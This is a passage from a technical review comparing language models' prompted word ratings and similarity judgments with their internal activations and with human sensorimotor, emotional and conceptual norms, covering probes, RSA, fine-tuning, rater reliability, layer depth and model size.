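*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely a model's answers reflect its activations. The study used 5,000 common English nouns and eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-4.

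In the forced-choice task, a model saw a noun and 16 candidates, and picked the two most closely related to it. The researchers divided the other 4,999 nouns into 313 such sets, so every noun was a candidate for every other noun exactly once. In the free-association task, the model saw only the noun and wrote five words that came to mind. The researchers repeated this 126 times with some randomness in the output. Each task produced about 630 responses per noun, and together they took more than 17.5 million trials.

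The researchers then made a table for each task, with a row for each noun and a column for each response. They weighted the counts by

max(0, log [*P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) *P*(*j*))]),

where *P*(*i*, *j*) is the share of all responses in which noun *i* received response *j*, and *P*(*i*) and *P*(*j*) are the shares for that noun and that response overall. This gives less weight to responses that a model makes to almost everything. Two nouns are similar if their rows have a high cosine. *Dog* and *puppy*, for example, are similar if the model tends to choose the same words for both, even if it never chooses one for the other.

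To get activations, they put each noun into four kinds of text: 50 web sentences, a question about its meaning, and the instructions for each of the two tasks. They subtracted the average activation over all training nouns (or over the whole vocabulary for RSA), then calculated cosines between the nouns at each layer. RSA compared these cosines with the similarities from the model's answers over 500,000 pairs of nouns. The table gives correlations averaged over all models, layers and kinds of text, along with three other comparisons.

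| Compared with a model's activations | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | .74 |
| The model's forced choices | .43 |
| FastText, an older set of fixed word vectors | .20 |
| The model's free associations | .18 |
| BERT | .11 |

The activations are the same in every row, so the difference between .43 and .18 must come from the tasks and how the researchers analysed them. Free associations contain little information about weakly related words. If a model answers *dog* with *bark* and *leash*, that doesn't show whether dogs are more like chairs or galaxies, while forced choice requires such comparisons. The two tasks matched similar shares of a noun's five nearest neighbours in the activations, 20 and 18 per cent. For the 200 nearest, forced choice matched 29 per cent, while free association matched a smaller share than it had for the nearest five.

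Even forced choice is a coarse measure. Each noun has 626 chosen words, about one in eight of the vocabulary, and many of them are just the least unrelated words in a set with no good match. Candidates also appear alongside different words for each noun, so *leash* may be an easy choice for *dog* but lose to *kitten* and *kennel* for *puppy*. A correlation of .43 therefore doesn't mean that most of the model's information about word meaning is missing from its answers.

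A model's activations matched other models' activations much better than they matched its own answers, so it is unclear whether the answers reveal anything specific to the model. Schiekiera and colleagues tested this with a ridge regression that predicted similarities between the model's activations for held-out nouns. The other models' activations, FastText and BERT together gave an average *R*² of .569. Adding the model's forced choices raised it by .022, and adding its free associations raised it by .002. The gain from forced choices reached .159 for Gemma 2 9B when the activations came from web sentences.

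*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) reports a related test on grammar and word prediction. Across 21 open models, a model's answers didn't predict its own text probabilities any better than a nearly identical model would have.

Both studies compare models with themselves rather than with people, and neither uses rating scales. For the dispute about sensory meaning, the main lesson from Schiekiera and colleagues is that the same activations can match a model's answers well on one task and poorly on another. Low agreement on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence about the activations.

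### Fine-tuning on sensory ratings

If a model contains the information but its ratings don't reflect it well, a little training on the rating task might improve them. Wu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. They matched 3,930 English words from the Lancaster norms with Dutch translations that also had sensory ratings, then used 2,358 pairs for training and 1,572 for testing.

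The researchers trained three versions of the model: one on English ratings for all eleven sensory and motor dimensions, one on Dutch ratings for the six senses only, and one on 800 multiple-choice questions about perception. They then asked each version to rate each test word on one dimension at a time, and used RSA to compare these ratings with people's.

| Test | Before training | After English ratings | After Dutch ratings |
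|---|---|---|---|
| English words, all eleven dimensions | .192 | .724 | .577 |
| Dutch words, six senses | .125 | .641 | .721 |

Training in one language therefore helped considerably in the other. The Dutch training also raised the match for movement in English from .105 to .345, although it included no motor ratings. Multiple-choice training raised that match only to .140 and brought no improvement on five of the eleven single dimensions. But that version was trained on only 800 examples, compared with 25,938 for the version trained on English ratings, so the weak result may be due to the amount of training as well as the format.

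Wu and colleagues give two different correlations for the untrained model on the hand and arm movement dimension, .51 in one place and .14 in another. Dutch training raised the correlation to .68, which is a moderate gain from .51 but a very large one from .14.

Wu and colleagues conclude that training reorganised GPT-4o-mini's semantic space. Their main evidence is that how accurately the model rated a word before training was almost unrelated to how accurately it rated that word afterwards (a correlation of −.047 for the English version). But the model is closed, so they could measure only its ratings, and a simpler change could produce the same pattern. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that the same version of GPT-4o-mini rated words too high on all six senses, by 0.65 to 1.60 points on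 average. A model that rates everything too high makes its largest errors on words that people rate low. Once training corrects this, the remaining errors will fall on different words, even if the model's activations for those words have hardly changed.

Learning to give lower ratings can't explain the whole improvement, though. Subtracting a point from every rating would leave the rank correlations unchanged, but with English training they rose above .8 on seven of the eleven dimensions.

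### Whether the training taught the model or drew out what it had

The results on the test words are the best reason to think that the model already had much of the information. Wu and colleagues divided the translated pairs before training, so the model was not trained on ratings of the test words in either language. Learning that people rate *lemon* high for taste can improve the rating of *vinegar* only if the model already represents the two as similar in some relevant way. Training on 2,358 words could teach the model how people use the scale and which of its existing information to use for each question, but it could hardly teach the model what the other 1,572 words mean.

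This makes fine-tuning much like a regression probe, with the same weakness, since the model may have learned only to rate foods high for taste. A similar objection applies to the improvement in motor ratings, because people tend to handle the things they experience by touch, so better touch ratings could also improve hand ratings.

Changing the question can also improve a model's ratings without any training. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the full human instructions and averaged ten answers per word, while Wu and colleagues used a short question and a single answer. The correlations with human ratings were similar for taste (.40 for Lee, .36 for Wu) and touch (.38 and .32), but not for sight (.33 and −.08). The two studies used different selections of Lancaster words, which may explain part of the difference for sight, but the short question probably contributed too. Even .33 is low,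 so better instructions alone didn't improve the ratings as much as fine-tuning did.

The amount of training a model needs would help show whether fine-tuning teaches it something new or draws out what it already knows. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) taught a model the identifiers of medical terms. The model finished learning the identifiers it already partly knew by the tenth pass through the data, but was still learning the others up to the twentieth. In *To Words and Beyond* (2026), a few hundred examples were generally enough to bring models' ratings into line with human data, even for how memorable words are, where untrained models' ratings had shown no correlation with people's. This suggests that models often need little more than an explanation of the task. Wu and colleagues used only one amount of training, 2,358 words, so their study can't show whether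 100 would have worked nearly as well. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a formal framework for separating the two effects of fine-tuning, which researchers could apply to tests that vary the amount of training.

The results best fit the explanation that GPT-4o-mini already had information about the words but had to learn how to turn it into human-like ratings. They don't show that this information came from text, because OpenAI also trained the model on images.

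### Ratings and activations from the same model

*The Grounding Gap*, by Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), comes closest to a direct test. They asked 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, touch, emotion and time, and looked for the same dimensions inside two of the models, the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3.

The smaller Gemma's ratings on the five sensory dimensions had an average correlation of −.086 with people's. Chlapanis and colleagues examined its activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They recorded each feature when the model was about to list a noun's properties, and correlated it with the human ratings. For most dimensions, the best feature in the two models reached .6 to .8. In the smaller model, a feature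 that responds to edible things correlated at .575 with people's sensory ratings. The smaller model's activations therefore contained at least some sensory information, even though its stated sensory ratings did not match people's.

These correlations are somewhat too high because the researchers picked the best features using the same ratings. But with 751 nouns, the correlation between unrelated numbers is typically only about .04 away from zero. Even the best of many thousands of unrelated features would usually correlate below .2, so selection can't explain correlations of .6. The more serious doubt is that the feature for edible things, like many probes for taste, may only separate foods from everything else.

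Chlapanis and colleagues also found a gap between how models rate words on a dimension and how they use that dimension unprompted. When models listed properties of abstract words such as *justice*, they gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions or inner states. The researchers compared how often models and people gave each kind of property for each word. No model's frequencies correlated above .37 with people's, although two groups of people would correlate at about .97. On the rating task, the best model reached .76, against a human ceiling that the paper gives as .89 in one place and .78 in another. So even a model that rates emotion well may not mention it where people would.

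*Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compares language models' activations and prompted choices with human judgments of which of two words is more like a third. These judgments concern overall similarity, so they can't show whether a model lacks information about smell or leg movement in particular. No published study appears to have compared prompted ratings, RSA and regression probes using the same open model, words and sensorimotor dimensions.

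Such a study could use a few thousand Lancaster words. If a probe predicted the smell ratings of new words well, both among foods and among other things, but the model's own ratings were poor, the problem would be in how the model reports the information. If the probe also failed, even though human raters agreed well with each other, the activations would probably lack the information, or at least not hold it in a form that a linear probe can read. RSA would also show whether smell contributes much to the distances between words, which a probe can't. The researchers could then fine-tune the model on 50, 200 or 1,000 of the words that trained the probe, and see how many it needed for its ratings to become as accurate as the probe's.

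They would also have to decide when to record the activations. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave a text-only Qwen3 model captions of pictures, with or without an instruction to imagine seeing the pictures. The instruction made the activations for the text the model went on to write more like those of an image model, but it made the activations for the caption itself less like them. A model may therefore work out some visual information only as it writes, and a probe on the word alone would miss it.

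The question can change the activations too. Martorell and Bianchi (*Don't Ask*, 2026) asked eight models to rate their own state during conversations, such as how happy or interested they were, and compared the answers with probes for the same states. Where the two were clearly related, the probe explained 2.0 per cent of the variation in ratings when read before the question, but 13.6 per cent when read at the start of the answer. Self-ratings of mood are very different from ratings of words, but a question about smell could have the same effect. Recording activations at the word and at the start of the answer would show whether the information is missing from the beginning or lost before the model gives its rating.

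Martorell and Bianchi also found that a rating was more closely related to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of 32 cases. A test of word ratings would need the same check, since a model's smell ratings might follow its taste probe as closely as its smell probe.

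## Which dimensions are missed once noise and concreteness are taken into account

Raw scores are a poor guide to which dimensions a model misses, partly because they depend on the human ratings as well as on the model. If people disagree about how much leg movement a word involves, even a perfect model will match their ratings poorly. If nearly every word has a smell rating close to zero, the score may depend on differences too small to mean anything. A model can also score well on one dimension only because it captures a related one, such as concreteness.

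### Disagreement among raters

*Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* reports how consistent its raters were on each dimension, using Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly. Alpha was .949 for taste but only .780 for torso movement and .698 for head movement. A model's correlation with the average ratings can reach at most roughly the square root of alpha, which is .97 for taste and .84 for head movement. A model that would correlate at .70 with perfectly reliable ratings on both dimensions would therefore score about .68 for taste and .58 for head movement, only because the head ratings are noisier.

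English speakers also seem to agree less about actions than about the senses. For *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, at least ten people rated each of 112 ambiguous words in each of four sentences. One person's ratings correlated with the others' average at about .47 for actions and .64 for senses. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human averages at .45 to .75. The correlations were weaker for actions than for senses, and the paper suggests this may be because the human raters disagreed more about actions.

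This can probably explain only a small part of the difference, because averaging over ten people removes most of the noise. Agreement of .47 for actions and .64 for senses would put the ceilings for the averages at about .89 and .95, so a model that scored .75 on a sense would still score about .71 on an action it captured equally well. The difference in agreement may itself be too large, because each person's correlation appears to pool all the senses and so is raised by differences between the senses' average ratings.

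Noise matters more when researchers compare a model with individual people. Xu and colleagues allowed for this by using the agreement between two people as a benchmark. The table shows how far GPT-4's agreement with individuals fell below that benchmark, in standard deviations. A negative number means GPT-4 agreed with people more than they agreed with one another.

| Other scales | Shortfall | Senses | Shortfall | Body parts | Shortfall |
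|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.79 | Sight | −0.47 | Hand and arm | −0.40 |
| Concreteness | −0.75 | Touch | −0.43 | Head | 0.05 |
| Imageability | −0.71 | Taste | 0.05 | Foot and leg | 0.18 |
| Size | −0.61 | Interoception | 0.11 | Mouth and throat | 0.27 |
| Dominance | −0.59 | Smell | 0.30 | Torso | 0.36 |
| Arousal | −0.46 | Hearing | 1.11 | | |
| Gender | 0.01 | | | | |

The benchmark suggests that disagreement among the human raters accounts for much of GPT-4's fairly low correlations with the average ratings for arousal, dominance and leg movement. Such disagreement can't explain the results of GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini, which were at least 1.25 standard deviations below the benchmark on every sense.

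A short word list also adds noise. In Gupta and colleagues' test of invented words, the correlation between predicted ratings and students' choices was .54 for taste and .18 for smell. With 28 words for each sense, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, about .21 to .76 for taste and −.21 to .52 for smell. Because the intervals overlap so much, the experiment is weak evidence that smell is harder to recover than taste.

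### Ratings that bunch near zero

Suppose people rate *lemon* 4.5 and *soup* 4.0 for taste, and rate eight other things, such as *chair* and *cloud*, from 0 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05. A model gives the two foods the same ratings as people do but puts the other eight in reverse order. Pearson's correlation between the model's ratings and the human ratings is .99, while Spearman's is −.02. Pearson's depends almost entirely on the two foods, while Spearman's gives the order of *chair* and *cloud* as much weight as the difference between *chair* and *lemon*.

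*Psycholinguistic Word Features* reports the same kind of disagreement in real data. Across eight models, Pearson's correlations for taste and smell were considerably higher than Spearman's. The researchers then rounded all ratings to whole numbers. In the example above, rounding would turn the eight low ratings into zeros and raise Spearman's correlation to 1. In the study it usually made little difference, so tiny differences near zero can't be the whole problem. By either measure, the models generally matched people better on the Glasgow scales than on the senses.

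Adjusting for rater agreement doesn't solve this problem, because alpha, like Pearson's correlation, depends heavily on the few words with high ratings. A high alpha therefore doesn't show that the order of the words near zero is reliable. In the Chinese norms, taste had the highest alpha of the eleven dimensions but the lowest Spearman correlation between predicted and human ratings (.39). Dividing .39 by the ceiling of .97 raises it only to .40, but noise in the order of the words near zero could still be lowering the correlation.

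### Dimensions that overlap

Taste and smell ratings correlate at .81 in the Chinese norms, so a model that gave each word's exact taste rating as its smell rating would score .81 on smell. The norms also report how much of each dimension's variation is not shared with the other dimensions: 84 per cent for interoception, 59 per cent for sight, 29 per cent for smell and 12 per cent for the torso. A correlation of .5 with the interoception ratings is therefore better evidence of dimension-specific information than the same correlation with the torso ratings.

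GPT-4 may separate some dimensions less well than people do. When it rated words in sentences, the pattern of correlations between dimensions closely resembled the pattern in human ratings (.88). But the correlation between its head and hand/arm ratings was stronger than people's by .36, and the correlation between its touch and foot/leg ratings was stronger by .26. One explanation is that GPT-4 partly rates how much a thing involves the body in general, whichever part the question names.

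Concreteness can cause the same problem because people can see most concrete things. In the norms that Xu and colleagues used, ratings of sight and concreteness correlate at .62, so a model that captured only concreteness could still score up to .62 on sight. Researchers can remove this overlap with a partial correlation:

*r*(*H*, *M* | *C*) = (*r*ₕₘ − *r*ₕ꜀ *r*ₘ꜀) / √[(1 − *r*ₕ꜀²)(1 − *r*ₘ꜀²)],

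where *H* stands for the human ratings, *M* for the model's and *C* for concreteness. If a model's sight ratings correlate at .70 with people's sight ratings and at .80 with concreteness, the partial correlation is only .43. This adjustment hardly changed the results of Xu and colleagues, so concreteness does not explain the differences between their scales. It may still explain much of a match in overall similarity.

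### Removing concreteness from similarity judgments

*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* tests this with 40 German nouns chosen to vary in concreteness. Forty people saw three nouns at a time and picked the odd one out, across all 9,880 possible sets of three. Each pair appears in 38 of these sets, once with each remaining noun. The more often people kept two nouns together, the smaller the distance between them in the human RDM. The task never mentioned concreteness, so people could group the nouns by any criterion.

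The human RDM correlated with the language models' RDMs at .14 to .53. It also correlated at .53 with an RDM built only from differences in concreteness, so concreteness alone matched people's choices about as well as the best language model did. Most of the models' RDMs also reflected concreteness, although GPT-2's did not.

The researchers then removed the contribution of concreteness, and the match between people and models fell by 20.6 per cent on average. Doing the same for word frequency, length or spelling similarity lowered it by less than 7.6 per cent. Concreteness matters more than these properties, but most of the match must come from something else, because a fall of 20.6 per cent would only reduce a correlation of .40 to about .32.

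The study also compares concreteness only with frequency, length and spelling, which have little to do with what a word means, so it can't show whether concreteness matters more than other aspects of meaning, such as valence or whether a thing is alive. The choice of nouns probably increased the influence of concreteness as well. If half of the nouns were clearly concrete and half clearly abstract, 7,600 of the 9,880 sets (77 per cent) would contain two of one kind and one of the other. Concreteness would offer an easy answer in all of these sets, but it would hardly help on a list of animals or tools.

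The model vectors were either fixed word vectors or the inputs to a model's first layer. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that vectors computed from a word in context did better than vectors of isolated words on all 58 measures they tested, so activations in context might match human ratings on more dimensions than concreteness.

### The gaps in animacy, emotion and socialness

Hong and colleagues report that models and people differ most on animacy, emotion and socialness, rather than on perception or movement, which is nearly the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found.

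The 766 words are nouns and verbs from eight stories told in Mandarin. Twenty Mandarin speakers rated each word without context on ten dimensions: perception, motor (bodily movement), space, time, socialness, animacy, emotion, attention, causality and drive (goals and needs). They rated emotion from −6 (very negative) to 6 (very positive) and the other dimensions from 1 to 7. GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 received the same instructions and rated every word five times.

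The ratings alone show little sign of a gap in emotion. Every model's ratings correlated significantly with people's on every dimension, except for GPT-3.5's on causality. RSA over dimensions also showed broad similarity, and the four other models matched people better than GPT-3.5 did. However, space stood out most from the other dimensions in the human ratings, while animacy stood out more in the models' ratings.

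The main evidence for the gaps comes from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Hong and colleagues recorded a speaker telling the stories and 22 listeners hearing them. They used the word ratings to predict the speaker's brain activity, then used that prediction to predict each listener's activity. If emotion ratings improve the final prediction, this suggests that the speaker's and listeners' brains respond to emotional meaning in related ways.

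When all ten dimensions were used together, human and model ratings predicted the listeners' brain activity about equally well, and both did better than random ratings. Hong and colleagues also compared how strongly each dimension linked 100 pairs of speaker and listener brain regions. The models' pattern differed most from the human pattern for animacy.

They also tested whether adding one of a model's dimensions improved a prediction that already used all ten human ones. An improvement would mean that the model's ratings contained relevant information that the human ratings lacked.

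| Dimension | Models whose ratings improved the prediction |
|---|---|
| Emotion | all five |
| Attention | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| Causality | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 |
| Socialness, drive | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o |
| Perception, motor, space, time | GPT-3.5 |
| Animacy | none |

These results support the conclusion about emotion much better than those about animacy and socialness. Animacy differed most in the comparison of brain regions but not at all in this test, and socialness stood out less than attention or causality. For GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, brain patterns based on the model's animacy ratings predicted listeners' comprehension of the stories better than patterns based on its ratings of any other dimension.

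### Why the results on emotion differ

The language is unlikely to explain why social and emotional dimensions are missed. In *A large dataset of semantic ratings and its computational extension*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of 17,940 Chinese words on six dimensions, with definitions and scales very similar to those of Hong and colleagues. Each average came from thirty people, and reliability was above .93 for every dimension. Ridge regression on vectors from MacBERT, a Chinese relative of BERT, predicted the ratings of held-out words at .90 for socialness and .89 for emotion, compared with .91 for sight and .84 for movement. Mandarin text therefore contains plenty of information about social and emotional meaning. Overlap with the sensory dimensions is also unlikely to explain these scores, because most correlations between the dimensions were low.

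The choice of words may matter more, because words from ordinary stories are mostly neutral. The average emotion ratings in Hong and colleagues' list have a standard deviation of only 0.87 on a scale that spans 12 points. If a model's ratings differed from people's by random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation would be .66 on these words, compared with .89 on a more emotional list where the human ratings have a standard deviation of 2. The narrow range of ratings could therefore make a model look worse at emotion, but it can't explain why the clearest gap appears in the brain data.

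The way the brain analysis encodes emotion is a better explanation. Hong and colleagues converted the emotion ratings to a scale from 1 to 7, where a neutral word gets a 4, and assigned 0 to every moment without a rated word. The converted human ratings average about 4.15, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the emotion signal jumps from 0 to about 4 at nearly every rated word, whatever the word means. It may have improved the predictions mainly by marking when words occurred.

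The human ratings may not have covered this. Hong and colleagues combined all ten human dimensions into a single prediction of the speaker's activity, whereas they entered the model's emotion ratings as a separate signal with its own weights. Their random ratings kept the timing of the words but varied over the whole scale, so they would mark that timing less clearly than a nearly constant signal.

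If timing is responsible, it should hardly matter which model supplies the emotion ratings. Consistent with this, Hong and colleagues found that the overlap with the human ratings differed significantly between models on every dimension except emotion. They could test the explanation directly by adding the human emotion ratings as a separate signal. If these improved the prediction as much as the models' ratings did, the result would not show a difference between models and people.

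The RSA over dimensions has a related problem because it uses cosine distance, which depends on average ratings as well as on how words differ. Given the human averages and standard deviations, space and animacy would have a cosine distance of 0.25 if their ratings were uncorrelated. Adding two points to every space rating would reduce this to 0.15 without changing the order of the words. Space also varies more relative to its average than any other dimension, so it would stand out most even if all ten dimensions were unrelated. A model that uses the scales differently from people can therefore rank the words in the same way but produce a different arrangement of dimensions, which correlation distance would avoid.

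The study also used only one speaker. Having 22 listeners makes it less likely that one unusual listener explains the results, but another speaker might emphasise different words or tell the stories with more emotion. For now, the study is weak evidence that models miss emotional meaning, and it doesn't outweigh the close matches on valence in both prompted ratings and activations.

### Recovered, missed and disputed dimensions

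The evidence of recovery is clearest for valence, concreteness and sight. GPT-4's ratings of all three agreed with individual people's ratings at least as well as those people agreed with one another, and regressions on text-based vectors also predict valence and sight well. Social meaning belongs in this group too, because regressions recover it in both English and Chinese.

Studies disagree about whether time and space are missed. Regressions predicted both poorly on the attributes of Binder and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues predicted general ratings of time at .89 and space at .91. Wang and colleagues trained on over thirty times as many words and asked raters broader questions. Recognising that *airport* has something to do with space is easier than judging whether a word involves moving away.

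Whether models miss taste and smell is disputed, because regressions that predict these ratings may only be separating foods from other things. Hearing is disputed because it was GPT-4's worst dimension in prompted ratings, yet regressions predict it well from BERT and from Chinese word vectors. Animacy is disputed for a similar reason, since BERT's activations predict very well how strongly people associate a word with humans.

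No broad kind of meaning is missing under every method. The best candidates for real gaps are narrower distinctions, such as which part of the body moves and how slow or dark something is. Regressions by Turton and colleagues explained less than half the variation in ratings of slowness and darkness. Those scores are not adjusted for disagreement among raters, so even these gaps may partly reflect noise in the ratings.

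## How the match changes with layer, context and model size

When a regression predicts ratings of slowness badly, the cause may be the wrong layer, the wrong kind of input or too small a model. Researchers have varied all three. Putting the word in a sentence consistently improves predictions, and a model's last layer is usually a poor choice. The results on model size conflict, partly because size seems to affect a model's answers more than its activations and because large and small models also differ in other ways.

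### The effect of context

In the broadest test, Tikhomirova and Wulff used ridge regression to predict 58 measures of words from every layer of ten models. Five are encoders with 304 to 570 million parameters and 24 layers, including BERT Large. The other five are decoders with 14 to 32 billion parameters and 24 to 64 layers, including Gemma-3-27B. All the words came from one list of 9,966, chosen so that the measures shared as many words as possible, which makes differences between measures less likely to come from different words.

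Each model processed a word alone, in a question about its meaning, and in fifty web sentences. Selectivity is the score on real ratings minus the score on shuffled ones. Context raised median selectivity by 0.112 compared with the word alone. Plain *R*² rose by 0.106, so nearly all of the gain came from better predictions rather than a lower score on the shuffled ratings.

The question "What is the meaning of the word …?" gave a better match than the word alone, even though it puts the same text around every word and so offers no clue about any particular one. Part of the gain from sentences must therefore come from what the model computes about a word in running text, rather than from clues such as *aroma* near *garlic*. The fifty sentences improved the match further, and clues may explain this improvement. Tikhomirova and Wulff doubt that this improvement justifies running a model fifty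 times per word.

Examples in the prompt are another kind of context that improves the match. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B a definition instead of a word, to avoid the ambiguity of words such as *bat*. They put a list of examples before the definition, each pairing the definition of another concept with the matching word. The target definitions stayed the same as the list grew, but the resulting vectors agreed better with human similarity ratings, and the correlation reached .78 with 72 examples.

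The distances between concepts also became more stable as the model received more examples. Their correlation with the distances after 120 examples was .80 after one example and .97 after 24. Researchers who give a model very little context may therefore measure an arrangement of concepts that changes with more context.

### The last layers

The last layer didn't have the highest selectivity for any of the 58 measures in any of the ten models. Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest that training shapes this layer for predicting missing or upcoming tokens. They add that the information may still be there, but in a form that a linear regression can't easily use.

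They also counted how often the best layer fell in the last fifth of a model. If best layers were spread evenly, this would happen in 20 per cent of cases.

| Models | Best layer in the last fifth, by selectivity | Best layer in the last fifth, by plain *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Decoders | 0.86% | 0.52% |
| Encoders | 7.41% | 29.66% |

The percentages are consistent with 580 cases for each type of model (58 measures, five models and two kinds of context), so the 0.86 per cent would be five cases. For decoders, the last layers are clearly a poor choice by both scores. For encoders, the answer depends on the score. By plain *R*², their last layers were the best more often than an even spread across layers would predict.

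The two scores can disagree like this only if the score on shuffled ratings varies from layer to layer. One possible cause is the ridge penalty, whose effect depends on the scale of the vectors. Multiplying every coordinate by 10 has the same effect as dividing the penalty α by 100. Unless researchers rescale the vectors first, a layer with larger numbers gets a weaker penalty, so the regression overfits the shuffled ratings and predicts them less well for new words. The layer's selectivity then rises even though the real predictions haven't improved. Plain *R*² is therefore the better score for someone who only wants to predict ratings from an encoder.

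The losses in the late layers were also fairly small, and all were smaller than the gain from context. In decoders, the late layers were on average 0.07 below the best layer in selectivity and 0.051 below it in *R*². In encoders, the drops were 0.054 in selectivity and 0.027 in *R*².

Selectivity also peaked later and more sharply when the models were given a word without context. With context, it stayed at 80 to 90 per cent of its peak through much of the network. Two researchers studying the same model could therefore disagree about whether a kind of meaning is in a few late layers or in most of them, only because one left out the context. The pattern also varied by model, with RoBERTa Large doing about equally well over many layers and Qwen3-32B peaking sharply in the middle.

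### Which measures peak early

The best single layer is an unstable measure of depth when many layers score almost the same. Tikhomirova and Wulff therefore also calculate a centre of mass, which averages the positions of all the layers and gives more weight to those with higher selectivity:

centre of mass = Σ λ(ℓ) Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ).

Here λ(ℓ) = ℓ/*L* is the relative depth of layer ℓ in a model with *L* layers, and Δ(ℓ) is the selectivity at layer ℓ minus the selectivity at the model's worst layer. The following example uses an imaginary model with five layers.

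| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Selectivity for word frequency | .50 | .60 | .55 | .45 | .40 |
| Selectivity for valence | .40 | .50 | .60 | .60 | .50 |

For frequency, subtracting the lowest value leaves .10, .20, .15, .05 and 0. The centre of mass is (0.2 × .10 + 0.4 × .20 + 0.6 × .15 + 0.8 × .05)/.50, or 0.46. For valence it is 0.70. Without the subtraction, the centres of mass would be 0.57 and 0.62, because the selectivity that all layers share moves every measure's centre of mass towards the middle.

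The subtraction makes the result sensitive to a low value in a single layer. If selectivity in layer 5 fell to .10 for both measures, the centres of mass would be 0.49 and 0.54, even with the first four layers unchanged. The size of the gap between two measures therefore means little, especially in models whose last layers perform poorly. The order of the measures is more robust, and Tikhomirova and Wulff rely mainly on it.

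The match with word frequency peaked in early layers, while the match with emotional, social and experiential measures peaked in later ones. This is plausible, because a token embedding can already carry information about how common a word is. Whether *plot* is exciting depends on which meaning the sentence uses, and a model needs some layers to identify that meaning from context.

With vectors averaged over sentences, the order in which the measures peaked correlated at more than .30 between every pair of models, and at more than .70 between some models of the same type. The models therefore share a broad order, but encoders and decoders agree on it only loosely. The agreement between models remained after Tikhomirova and Wulff removed the 15 of 58 measures that count how often a word occurs or how many documents contain it, so it isn't explained by these measures, which one would expect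 to peak together because they are so similar.

The order is too coarse to show whether smell and leg movement, for example, peak at different depths. The motor group also includes interoception, so its average partly reflects feelings such as hunger.

Turton and colleagues looked for finer differences in 2020, using BERT Base, which has 12 layers. For each of Binder and colleagues' 65 attributes, they rescaled the *R*² across layers to run from 0 to 1, then sorted the attributes into three groups by the shape of the curve. *R*² peaked in the later layers for two of the groups and in the middle layers for the third, which was smaller.

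Turton and colleagues then checked whether these groups followed the domains that Binder and colleagues had defined, such as vision and hearing. They used the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of items belongs together. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones, and here it was 0.02. Three groups can't exactly match a larger number of domains, so the score couldn't reach 1, but it would have been far above 0.02 if each domain had stayed within one group. The researchers did notice that one group contained several attributes related to people, such as face and speech, and another contained six of the seven hearing attributes. With 65 attributes in three groups, some patterns like this will appear by chance.

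The layer also made little practical difference. Using the best layer for each attribute, instead of one layer for all, raised BERT Base's mean *R*² only from .667 to .678. Some of this gain is luck, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The study included no measures of word frequency, so it neither supports nor contradicts the order that Tikhomirova and Wulff found.

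### Similarity judgments in small models

*Cat, Rat, Meow* tests the activations and answers of 32 models against human judgments of word similarity. The models come from six families and have 270 million to 9 billion parameters. People saw three words and chose which of two was closer in meaning to the third. The analysis used 2,539 triplets, each with at least 17 human judgments and a clear majority. The task measures overall similarity, not ratings on named dimensions.

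To get a choice from activations, the researchers gave a model each of the three words separately and took whichever of the two candidates had a vector with the higher cosine to the third word's vector. They also asked the instruction-tuned models the question directly, since developers have trained these models further to follow requests. The score is the share of triplets on which the model agrees with the human majority, so guessing gives .50.

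| Instruction-tuned model | Parameters | Activations, best layer | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | .80 | .44 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | .78 | .57 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | .79 | .70 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | .79 | .79 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | .80 | .48 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | .81 | .69 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | .82 | .82 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | .79 | .70 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | .82 | .83 |

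Model size strongly affected the answers but had almost no effect on how well the activations matched human choices. The smallest Qwen model answered no better than chance, yet its activations matched the majority choice as often as those of the largest. Invalid answers explain little of this, since they were only 4 per cent of its responses. The OpenELM models almost never gave a valid answer, but their activations scored .77 to .81 after instruction tuning. In this size range, a small model's poor answers are therefore weak evidence about how well its activations match human choices.

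The activation scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best layer using the same triplets they used to score it. This should have favoured larger models slightly, since they usually have more layers to choose from, but they still scored only a little higher than smaller ones.

Many of the triplets also seem easy. For *waterwheel*, the choice was between *watermill* and *fingerlike*. If small models already solve the easy triplets and larger ones improve only on the few hard ones, the total score will understate the improvement. On one harder triplet, most people thought *meow* was closer to *cat* than *rat* was, but *rat* was closer in the activations of every model without instruction tuning. People may sometimes match a word with something associated with it, where the models' activations match it with another thing of the same kind.

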